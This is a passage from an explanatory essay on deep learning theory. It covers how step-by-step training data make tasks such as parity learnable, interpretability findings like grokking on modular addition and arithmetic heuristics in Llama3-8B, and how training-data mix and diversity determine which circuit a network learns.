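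The steps also remove the sensitivity problem, because flipping a bit can affect a single step in only two ways, however long the input is. Hahn and Rofin found little fragility in transformers trained on running parity, even at lengths of around 300 bits. Lintilhac and Shaikh's error bound grows linearly with length when the data include the steps and exponentially when they do not. The experiments also suggest that single-pass training fails, although a large upper bound does not prove that it must.

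Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, takes this much further. A linear next-token predictor chooses each token with nothing more than weighted sums of the tokens so far. If the only tokens are 0 and 1, this amounts to checking whether one weighted sum reaches a threshold. No single check of this kind can compute the parity of even two bits. A few in a row can compute the parity of many. For 1011, which has three ones, the predictor can write:

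1. Is the count at least 4? No, so write 0.
2. Is the count, minus 4 times the first token, at least 2? Yes, so write 1.
3. Is the count, minus 4 times the first token and 2 times the second, at least 1? It is exactly 1, so write 1.

The three tokens are the count of 1s in binary, 011, and the third is the parity. An input of 1,000 bits takes only ten tokens.

Malach proves a similar result for every function that a program can compute efficiently. For any distribution over inputs of a given length, there is a dataset of step-by-step examples from which a linear next-token predictor can efficiently learn a close approximation of the function. The proof turns the program into a circuit of threshold checks, whose number grows only polynomially with the program's running time. The dataset lists the result of every check in order, so each token is a linear threshold function of earlier tokens.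 Simple methods for learning such functions have existed for decades. Errors can accumulate along the chain, so keeping the chance of any mistake in 1,000 steps to at most 1% requires an error rate of about 0.001% per step.

Malach also trained a small network without attention to multiply four-digit numbers, using sequences that showed every step of the multiplication. It got 96.9% of unseen products exactly right, while GPT-4 got 5.3% in an earlier study. The comparison favors the small network, which had trained on 100 million sequences for this one task. Still, the result supports Malach's view that much of the ability came from the training data and not from the architecture.

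### How many examples does it take?

Malach's proof learns a separate predictor for each position in the chain, so the number of examples needed grows with the number of steps, T. A language model instead uses the same weights at every step. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) model this weight sharing in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. They assume that one fixed rule from a known class produced every step without error, that all chains have the same length, and that test questions come from the training distribution. At test time, they score only the final answer.

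The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the class of rules is. A common measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, D, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label yes or no in every possible combination.

| | Only final answers in the data | All steps in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed, ignoring constants and accuracy | up to D × T | at most D × log T |
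| Computation, if single steps are easy to learn | can be infeasible | feasible |

With D = 100 and T = 1,000, that is 100,000 examples if the steps are hidden and about 1,000 if they are visible. When the steps are visible, m examples contain mT places where a wrong rule could be detected, and the number of ways that the class can behave on them grows slowly with T. When the steps are hidden, the proof has to allow for up to 2^T possible chains behind each answer, and the logarithm of 2^T is proportional to T.

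The saving in computation matters more. Joshi and colleagues consider rules that generate each bit of a chain by applying a linear threshold to the previous d bits. About d² examples that show only the final answer contain enough information to learn such a rule, however long the chain is. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can use those examples to reliably get an error rate below 50% by a fixed margin. This obstacle is stronger than the one in the parity problem, where gradient descent fails but solving equations works. If the examples also include the intermediate steps, ordinary linear programming learns the rule.

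They also construct a class that covers all programs, in the form of Turing machines, which are simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Each token in the chain records one step of the machine. Their bound implies that fewer than 400,000 examples are enough for 99% accuracy, with 99% confidence, on any machine with 100 internal states. This number is the same whether the machine runs for a thousand steps or a billion, although training takes longer for longer runs. This is possible because they build the ability to read such a record into the class. Only a table of 300 instructions is left to learn, and it can be read off the training data entry by entry.

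### Who supplies the steps?

Malach acknowledges that data with such long chains might be costly or impossible to get. Writing out every step of a program also requires already having the program. Chains can be shorter, but each step is then harder to learn. If every step combines k bits of a parity, the chain shrinks to about n/k steps, while the computation needed to learn a step grows exponentially with k.

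Even correct steps can be insufficient if they come from different sources. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) considers two sources that always reach the same answers by different routes, with each supplying the steps for its own share of the questions. A learner can imitate each source on that share, but it may have no feasible way to tell which imitation to trust on a new question. The paper proves that the task can then be cryptographically hard, even if every training example names its source. Learning becomes efficient again if the learner can choose which questions each source works through. Real collections also mix styles in this way. For example, MathInstruct combines 13 sets of worked solutions, some in ordinary language and some as executable programs.

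The steps don't always have to appear in the model's answers. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies hidden-subset parity, with the chosen bits combined in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. Training starts with all the intermediate results visible and blanks out one more level at each stage. With eight chosen bits there are three stages, after which the transformer gives the answer in a single pass. Training still requires the full set of steps at the start, and the proof uses a simplified transformer whose attention pattern already reflects the levels.

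With reinforcement learning, a model could instead generate its own steps and receive a reward when the final answer is right. For parity, this mostly brings back the original difficulty, because a random chain ends in the right bit half the time and the reward gives little information about which steps were correct. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* describes a compromise in which the model sees part of a worked solution during reinforcement learning. This method solved a task made of linked parities on which fine-tuning followed by standard reinforcement learning failed. Joshi, Magen and colleagues write that reinforcement learning has driven major advances in language models but builds on what the models learned from earlier training data.

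### From universal approximator to universal learner

A universal approximator can approximate any continuous target function closely with some choice of weights. A universal learner, in Malach's sense, can also find a good predictor for any efficiently computable target in a reasonable time, given a dataset suited to that target. Universal learning is a much stronger premise for the claim that deep learning is enough, but the hardness results rule out a learner that succeeds efficiently on every such target from whatever examples are available.

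Malach concludes that if some program would amount to AGI, then training a simple next-token predictor on the right data could in theory produce AGI. That is correct, but the data used in the proof are step-by-step records of that program running, which nobody has. Since the theorem already holds for linear predictors, the result depends mostly on the data and gives no particular reason to favour large neural networks.

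In practice the requirements may be milder, because these theorems cover worst cases. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that neural networks optimise and generalise better than classical theory can guarantee or explain. Human writing also contains many intermediate steps, in textbooks, proofs, code and worked solutions, so ordinary training data are quite plausibly good enough for skills that people have written out in this way. This is less plausible for skills that people use but cannot describe step by step, and for methods that nobody has discovered yet.

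## What do trained networks build inside themselves?

The theorems about training concern a network's outputs and don't explain how it computes them. Two networks can agree on every training example even if one has memorized the answers and the other computes them by a general method. Only the second is likely to be right on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which of these a network is doing by examining its weights and its activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input.

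### Circuits and how to test them

A circuit is a part of a trained network that carries out an identifiable step of computation. In a transformer, a circuit can include attention heads and neurons. Each attention layer has several heads, each of which computes its own weighted average. The neurons are the units of the feed-forward blocks that follow attention. To find a circuit, researchers change parts of the network while it runs and measure how the output changes.

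Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this with four language models that complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In one of their methods, activation patching, they ran a model on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its activations. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced a single component's activation with the saved one. If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the component carries information that the answer depends on. If nothing changes, either the component is irrelevant to the task or other components can compensate for it.

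Another method, ablation, disables a part by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. If the model then fails, the part was necessary. To find out whether a circuit is also sufficient, researchers keep the circuit and ablate everything else. Nikankin and colleagues score the result like this:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

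Each term is the model's score for the right answer divided by its highest score for any answer. The circuit in Llama3-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights, averaged 0.96 across the four basic operations. This result establishes where the model does arithmetic but doesn't explain how it does it.

Some circuits are fairly easy to read. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Chris Olah traced the weights of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A unit that responds to cars gets strong inputs from units that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies, in the positions where a car has them. Those units combine detectors for shapes and edges, and many categories share the same edge detectors. According to *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, the team also made the speculative claim that analogous circuits form in different models.

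Language models contain induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next word. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) illustrates the circuit in a two-layer transformer. A head in the first layer records, at each word's position, the word before it. A head in the second layer finds a position whose record matches the current word and copies the word there. The circuit works for arbitrary words because it only compares and copies them.

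### Modular addition: memorising first, generalising later

The most complete account of a learned circuit concerns modular addition, which works like addition on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 60 + 70 is 17, because the count returns to 0 after 112.

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic tables of this kind, with 97 numbers instead of 113. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the networks on a random part of each table and tested them on the rest. In the best-known run, a network trained on half of a division table got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising for the first 100,000. After about a million steps, it got nearly all the unseen examples right too. The researchers called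 this delayed generalisation "grokking". It did not happen for every table. On x³ + xy² + y, the networks only memorised the training examples, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. The researchers then worked out from the weights how it was adding.

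### The learned method on a small clock

An ordinary clock, with 12 written as 0, illustrates the method. On this clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2.

The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, and it combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

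cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1; for 5, they are −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

To read off the answer, the network gives every candidate c, at angle C, the score cos(A + B − C). The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others, but near misses do almost as well. Here, 3 gets 0.87. On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours of the right answer would get 0.998. The network solves this by using several circles at once, with a different step size on each. Suppose a second circle places the hours 150° apart instead of 30°:

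| Hours away from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with 30° steps | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score with 150° steps | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The right answer now scores 1 more than the next-highest answer, instead of 0.13 more. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five circles, with steps of 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours each score about −2.

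### Why this account is convincing

A network could have sines and cosines in its weights without depending on them, so Nanda and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the error much larger, while removing all the other frequencies reduced it by 70%. When they kept only the terms in the neurons' activations that the trigonometric method needs, the error fell by 77%. The method therefore accounts for the network's success, and the rest of the computation was mostly noise.

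They then tracked how the method developed during training by testing the network with only the five frequencies, and again with everything except them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised the training pairs. Between then and pass 9,400, the trigonometric circuit formed and accuracy on the training pairs came to depend on it, but accuracy on unseen pairs remained poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the memorised answers faded and stopped interfering with the circuit.

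The stored answers faded because of weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Memorising thousands of sums takes larger weights than the trigonometric circuit does. In these experiments, networks without weight decay or a similar penalty never generalised. But the million-step run by Power and colleagues generalised without weight decay, so it isn't always essential.

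Other networks may solve the same task differently. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account to other operations, such as combining rearrangements of objects. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that later work found qualitatively different mechanisms under other training settings, even for modular addition. Fully decoding one network therefore gives limited evidence about how another works.

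### Is deep learning a search for simple programs?

Many interpretability researchers are attracted to the hypothesis that deep learning works because training is a practical way to search for simple programs that explain the data. Modular addition is the clearest support for it. A program here is a solution made of small steps, each with only a few inputs, like the logic gates in a computer chip. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which dates from the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can compute it exactly, and even the approximations take exponentially long. According to the hypothesis, gradient descent finds similar solutions with much less computation.

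This would explain a 2017 result. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained the same image network on correct labels and on random ones. It fitted both but generalised only from the correct labels, which have a short explanation. This would also help explain why networks with different architectures often develop similar internal representations.

Proponents admit that their account has large gaps. They have no definition of "program" that suits continuous weights. We can gradually change a network's weights until it uses a different mechanism, with no obvious point at which it switches. Nor can we identify the program from the network's outputs alone, because a lookup table and the trigonometric method give the same 12,769 answers. Proponents also cannot yet explain how gradient descent finds simple programs without trying exponentially many. Clean results like the one for modular addition are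 rare, and current tools explain only a small part of the computation in large language models.

One reply to the last point is that a network may look messy only because researchers are describing it at the wrong level. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a microprocessor running video games and failed to recover how it worked, although it was certainly running programs. Their result is a fair warning, but the reply also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a failure to find a program would never count against it. The experiments on hidden-subset parity limit the hypothesis more firmly. There, gradient descent failed to find a very short program, so if training favours simple programs, "simple" has to mean something other than short.

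### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to produce internal structure much less orderly than a program's. Its main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by taking each pixel's position and outputting its colour. These networks are unusually easy to inspect, because any unit's activations across all the pixels also form a picture.

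Kumar and colleagues started with a network that people had evolved to draw a skull. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random initial weights, to reproduce the image. The two outputs look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later units handle features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers before the output seems to represent the symmetry, so the network has to produce the two halves of the face separately.

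They also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, and the picture usually remained a recognisable skull. In the trained network, every weight they varied distorted the picture in meaningless ways. They call the trained network's internal structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes a single idea, such as the shape of a face, in several unconnected pieces. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

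The experiment shows that a network can give the right output for every possible input and still be disorderly inside. It is weaker evidence about large models, because the trained network saw only one picture and nothing in its training rewarded it for computing the two halves together. A language model sees many sums, and one general method for them could replace much memorising. The evolved network also had a long history in which people had selected symmetrical pictures, so symmetry appeared well before the skull. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data, or a process like grokking, might unify a fractured network, but they expect the problem to persist where data are sparse, including at the frontiers of knowledge.

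Their examples from language models are only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time in another three. GPT-3 may have had separate mechanisms for counting different things, but a single unreliable mechanism could produce the same results, and the researchers tested only the outputs. GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake, which could mean either that the mechanisms have merged or that each now covers more cases.

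Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can produce more orderly features with some help. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks to draw Picbreeder images, removed units that nearly duplicated others and retrained what was left. Orderly features emerged mostly at one depth, which differed from picture to picture. To measure how orderly the features were, they altered each weight slightly and used an image-reading AI model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero on this measure, even with the same number of weights left, so sparsity alone was not enough.

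Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when its activations were hard to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had much more regular internals. When they added the same penalty to weight decay on division modulo 97, the median transformer needed about a twelfth as many training steps to generalise as with weight decay alone, not counting the training of the second network. This result connects orderly internals with correct answers on unseen inputs, which the skull experiment could not do because every pixel was in the training data.

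### How language models do arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer of Llama3-8B, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for good performance on arithmetic. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers, and the researchers found neither the schoolbook method nor a table of memorised answers in the circuit. One neuron, for example, is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as an even first number.

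The model adds up many small contributions like these. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 165, and a third those that end in 8. The only number whose score all three raise is 158, so the model can reach the answer without any single neuron calculating it.

The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types by the pattern that activates them, then disabled one type at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. The problems that the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, but together those neurons gave the right answer less support. For instance, a neuron might respond to most even numbers in the first position of a problem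 but not to 226.

Pythia-6.9B has public snapshots from different stages of training. In the earliest snapshot that was good at arithmetic, the heuristics were already the main mechanism, and no general algorithm replaced them later, unlike in modular addition.

However, the set-up made a step-by-step algorithm unlikely. The models received a number such as 226 as a single symbol rather than as separate digits, and they had to answer without chain of thought. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. Kumar and colleagues cite some evidence of similar rules in a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude. In a 2025 analysis, one of the contributions to its answer for 36 + 59 was a rule about the sum of two numbers of roughly that size.

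### Variables inside a language model

Language models also contain mechanisms that resemble the variables of symbolic AI. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B completes patterns of randomly chosen words. The third word repeats the first under the rule ABA and the second under ABB. Familiar associations between the words could not help, because the words were random, but after two complete examples the model finished a third correctly 95% of the time.

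Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads that do this in sequence:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the last word of each example with the words before it. Their output mainly represents the word's role, A or B, rather than the word itself.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use the roles in the examples to predict the role of the missing word.
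3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished pattern.

To test whether the heads really represent roles, the researchers used pairs of prompts like these:

| | Examples | Unfinished pattern | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 (ABA) | moon cat moon, salt tree salt | lamp river … | lamp |
| Prompt 2 (ABB) | cat moon moon, tree salt salt | river lamp … | lamp |

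The examples in both prompts end in the same words, and the right answer to both is "lamp", but the words play different roles. The researchers copied activations from prompt 2 into prompt 1. If the activations represented words, the answer should have stayed "lamp". If they represented roles, the model should have applied prompt 2's ABB rule to prompt 1's "lamp river" and answered "river". Patching certain early and middle heads did push the model towards "river", even though that is the wrong answer to both prompts. This result is hard to explain without something like a variable.

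The heads were also necessary. Disabling the highest-ranked heads in any one of the groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling low-ranked heads in the same layers had the same effect only when almost all of them were removed. The symbolic induction heads are largely separate from ordinary induction heads, which match literal words.

These variables are imperfect, because the heads' outputs still contain some information about the specific words. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why a language model's reasoning sometimes depends on the subject matter. The task also involves a very simple abstract rule, and the patching experiments used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. Even so, the finding is evidence against the claim that designers have to build symbols into a network. The transformer architecture probably helps these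 variables form, because attention already compares items with one set of numbers and retrieves their content with another.

### Telling an algorithm from a patchwork

You cannot tell from a network's outputs which kind of mechanism it has, as the two skulls show. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two internal representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still respond differently when someone intervenes. Finding a circuit is not enough either, because the circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 turned out to contain a bag of heuristics.

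The number of parts in a mechanism doesn't matter much either. The modular addition network also adds up partial scores, one from each circle, and no single score is decisive. But every circle applies the same rule to all 12,769 pairs of numbers, whereas the arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B cover limited ranges of numbers and sometimes fail to respond within those ranges.

A direct test is to replace the part of the network that supposedly carries out the proposed algorithm with the algorithm itself. If the network has learned the algorithm, its performance should stay about the same or improve, as it did for modular addition. If it has learned a patchwork, the replacement should change its answers, particularly by correcting errors where the patches fit badly.

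Researchers could also test whether a model reuses the same method to count different things. They could find the components it uses to count pencils, disable them, and then ask it to count chickens. If it has one method for counting, it should get worse at both. If it gets worse only at counting pencils, the methods are separate, which would be much better evidence of fracture than GPT-3's wrong answers.

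Both tests depend on finding the right components, which is still difficult in large models. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits traced through individual neurons need about as few components as circuits traced through the specially constructed features that many had thought necessary. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes models trained to be easier to interpret. For simple behaviours, these models contain small, understandable circuits that are sufficient on their own to produce the behaviour, but complex behaviour remains much harder to explain.

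A network that passes these tests has learned an algorithm only for a certain range of inputs. The modular addition network has places on its circles for only 113 symbols, so unlike the schoolbook method, it cannot handle larger numbers.

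## How do training data decide which circuit is learned?

Consider two rules for judging strings of brackets. The nesting rule accepts a string if every closing bracket has its own opening bracket somewhere to the left and no bracket stays open at the end. The counting rule accepts any string with as many opening brackets as closing ones. Both accept "(())" and both reject "((()". Only the counting rule accepts "())(", where the third bracket has no partner to its left.

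If the training data contain no strings like "())(", which have equal counts of opening and closing parentheses but improper nesting, the counting rule and the nesting rule both fit every label, so the labels don't determine which rule a network learns. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small transformers on data of this kind. Half of the 200,000 strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings from the same source. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal counts but improper nesting. Sixty-six networks accepted all of them, as the counting rule does. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90%, which is close to the nesting rule, and the rest rejected some but fewer than 90%.

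The same ambiguity occurs in language. Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb. The two rules give different results for "The dog that can wait will eat", which the first rule turns into "Can the dog that wait will eat?" These models also split into two groups. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite experiments in which the mix of sentence structures in the training data determined whether models learned the main-clause rule or a surface shortcut.

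### How tightly a solution constrains the weights

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use the local learning coefficient, λ, to explain why a network learns one solution rather than another that is equally accurate. This quantity comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, and measures how tightly a solution constrains the network's weights. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings with error within ε of the solution's, then V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks, so halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ.

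Suppose a network has a single weight w and its error is w². The error is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, a range of length 2√ε, so λ is ½. If the error is w⁴, which is flatter near zero, the range has length 2ε^¼ and λ is ¼. A second weight with its own squared error adds ½ to λ, while a weight that doesn't affect the error adds nothing. If each of d weights adds its own squared error, λ is d/2. Neural networks can have a much lower λ, because many changes to their weights cancel out or make no difference.

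To see why λ matters, imagine a learner that considers every weight setting at once and gives more probability to those that predict the training data better. This is Bayesian learning. After n examples, a setting whose average error exceeds the minimum by L has its probability multiplied by e^(−nL), relative to the best setting. (Error here means the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.) The factor is close to 1 if L is well below 1/n and negligible if L is far above it. The total probability of a solution is therefore roughly proportional to V(1/n), or n^(−λ). For two solutions A and B with equal error,

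log(probability of A / probability of B) ≈ (λ_B − λ_A) log n

If two solutions' coefficients differ by 1, the odds after 200,000 examples are about 200,000 to 1 in favour of the one with the lower coefficient, ignoring constant factors. If they differ by ½, the odds are about 450 to 1.

When the errors L_A and L_B differ, there is a second term:

log odds ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

Suppose A's coefficient is 5 lower than B's but its error is 0.001 higher. After 1,000 examples, the error term counts against A by 1 and the coefficient term favors it by 35, so A is far ahead. After 100,000 examples, those figures are 100 and 58, so B is ahead. With more data, a more complex solution that fits slightly better can therefore replace a simple one.

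The data also affect λ. A solution may classify a string correctly but so narrowly that a slight change to the weights would cause an error. If the training data contain many such strings, fewer of the neighbouring weight settings fit the data, and the solution's λ rises. Even strings on which both rules agree can therefore influence which rule a network learns.

All this describes Bayesian learning, whereas gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. Wang and Murfet assume that gradient descent tends to reach the solutions with high Bayesian probability, which they call a hypothesis with some support, not a theorem. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which the assumption is approximately true. Training has to take small steps, each based on a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise must change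 only slowly as the weights change. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that a noisy form of gradient descent drifts towards solutions that leave more directions free, with a pull that grows sharply near them. But that result is about the error on a fixed training sample, not the average error over the whole distribution that the Bayesian theory uses, so the match between gradient descent and the theory has to be checked by experiment.

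### Changing the data to change the circuit

Wang and Murfet start from the structure they want a network to learn and calculate which change to the data should produce it. They call this "patterning" and describe it as the reverse of interpretability, which looks for the structure a network has already learned. They take many small, noisy steps around a trained network's weights and record how the error on each example varies with the overall error. From this they estimate how much weighting that example more heavily would tighten or loosen the constraints on each part of the network.

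Their first experiment used a language model with 3 million weights, in two layers of eight attention heads each. From their measurements, the researchers identified a group of tokens (words or parts of words) that continue a repeated sequence, such as the later appearances of a rare biological term in an abstract. An induction circuit predicts these tokens. The researchers then trained 16 new models, four in each of four settings, in which these tokens counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual towards the error.

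With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier than usual and became stronger. Normally trained models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three. The reweighted models did somewhat worse on the original text.

A model unsurprisingly doesn't learn to continue repetitions when repetitions no longer count in training. It is more informative that the tokens were identified by measuring the network rather than by human guesswork. However, these measurements took about 500 times the computation needed to train the model once.

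The bracket task was a harder test. Wang and Murfet compared networks that had learned each rule, looking for training strings that constrained one solution much more than the other. They found two types:

- **Almost nested:** a properly nested string followed by two extra closing brackets, such as "(())))".
- **Almost equal:** a string with two more brackets of one kind than the other, in which closing brackets are ahead of opening ones for at least as much of the string as the reverse.

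Both rules reject both types, so extra copies give no direct evidence about which rule is intended. The researchers replaced part of the training data with such strings and trained 100 networks on each version. They again tested the networks on strings with equal counts but improper nesting. A network that follows the nesting rule would reject all of these.

| Training data | Effect on the coefficients | Average share of test strings rejected |
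|---|---|---|
| Original | | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | Higher for nesting, almost unchanged for counting | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | Lower for both, especially nesting | 49.7% |

As the theory predicted, the first change made the nesting solution more constrained, and all 100 networks learned to count. The second change was meant to raise the coefficient of the counting solution. It moved the networks in the intended direction, but by lowering the coefficient of the nesting solution instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which is accurate for very small changes to the data, may have been inaccurate for a large one.

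These results are good evidence that the mix of training data can determine which of two rules a network learns, even when the rules agree on every training example. They are less useful as a practical guide, because the researchers already knew both rules, had networks that followed each, and had used strings on which the rules disagree to tell those networks apart. Someone who has such strings could label them and add them to the training data. Patterning would be most valuable against a shortcut that nobody has noticed yet, which this experiment does not test.

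### Variety as well as quantity

Training data also differ in how many tasks they contain. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to work out a hidden formula from examples in the prompt. Each example paired a list of eight numbers, x, with y, a weighted sum of those numbers plus a little noise. The eight hidden weights defined the task. Each prompt gave up to 16 examples of a single task, and the model had to predict each y from the examples before it.

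A model can do this in two ways. It can memorise the training tasks and pick the one that best fits the prompt, or it can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any weights. Suppose there is only one hidden weight, and the training tasks were y = x and y = 3x. The prompt gives the example x = 2, y = 10, which comes from a new task, y = 5x. The first method picks y = 3x, the closer fit, and predicts 9 for x = 3. With noise like that in the experiments, ridge regression predicts about 14, which is much closer to the correct answer of 15.

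Raventós and colleagues found that the effect of more training depended on the number of distinct training tasks, with a threshold between 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) and 2¹⁵ (about 33,000). Somewhat below the threshold, more examples of the same tasks moved the model away from ridge regression and made it worse at new tasks. Above it, more examples of the same tasks moved the model towards ridge regression, even though memorising the tasks would have given the lowest possible training error.

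This is partly good news for brute-force deep learning, because the variety needed was finite and fairly modest. When the researchers increased the number of hidden weights from 8 to 16 and then to 32, the variety needed only about doubled each time, whereas the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. But more training data did not make up for a lack of variety. Adding layers to a small model also increased the variety needed, so a larger network can need more variety to learn the general method.

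Later work has revised the account of what happens above the threshold. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, model training as a trade-off between the two methods that favours lower error and penalises complexity. With only three fitted parameters, their model predicts a transformer's outputs throughout training very accurately on three kinds of task. The general method dominates early because it is simpler, but the memorising method fits the training tasks better and gains influence as evidence accumulates. The log-odds formula gives the same kind of crossover when the errors are unequal.

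Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that models above the threshold move only towards the general method. In one of their tasks, estimating the mix of balls in an urn, even models trained on many different urns drifted slowly towards memorising. The time until memorising took over grew more than proportionally with the number of urns, so with very diverse data it might never take over in practice. Wider networks memorised more. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, observed the same drift towards memorising in the regression task at intermediate diversity, and their measurements of the local learning coefficient supported a similar explanation.

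*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes two thresholds instead of one. The first depends on which circuit forms first, since more variety slows down memorising but the general circuit still forms at roughly the same time. The second probably comes from limited capacity, because beyond some number of tasks the network cannot store and retrieve them all. The general method can last above this second threshold, while below it memorising may only be delayed. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar sequence mathematically for documents generated from a fixed set of topics. The general solution appears first, and a specialised one later replaces it, which takes longer when there are more topics.

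In modular addition the order was the opposite, with the network memorising first and generalising later. The log-odds formula explains both outcomes. In modular addition both solutions fit the training pairs perfectly, so the network eventually settles on the simpler one. In the regression task the memorised solution fits better, so enough training can make up for its complexity.

### Training on altered inputs

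In adversarial training, an algorithm alters the training inputs at each step to raise the model's error, and the model learns from both the altered and the original inputs. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) used this method to test whether a model with simpler internal features also has smaller circuits.

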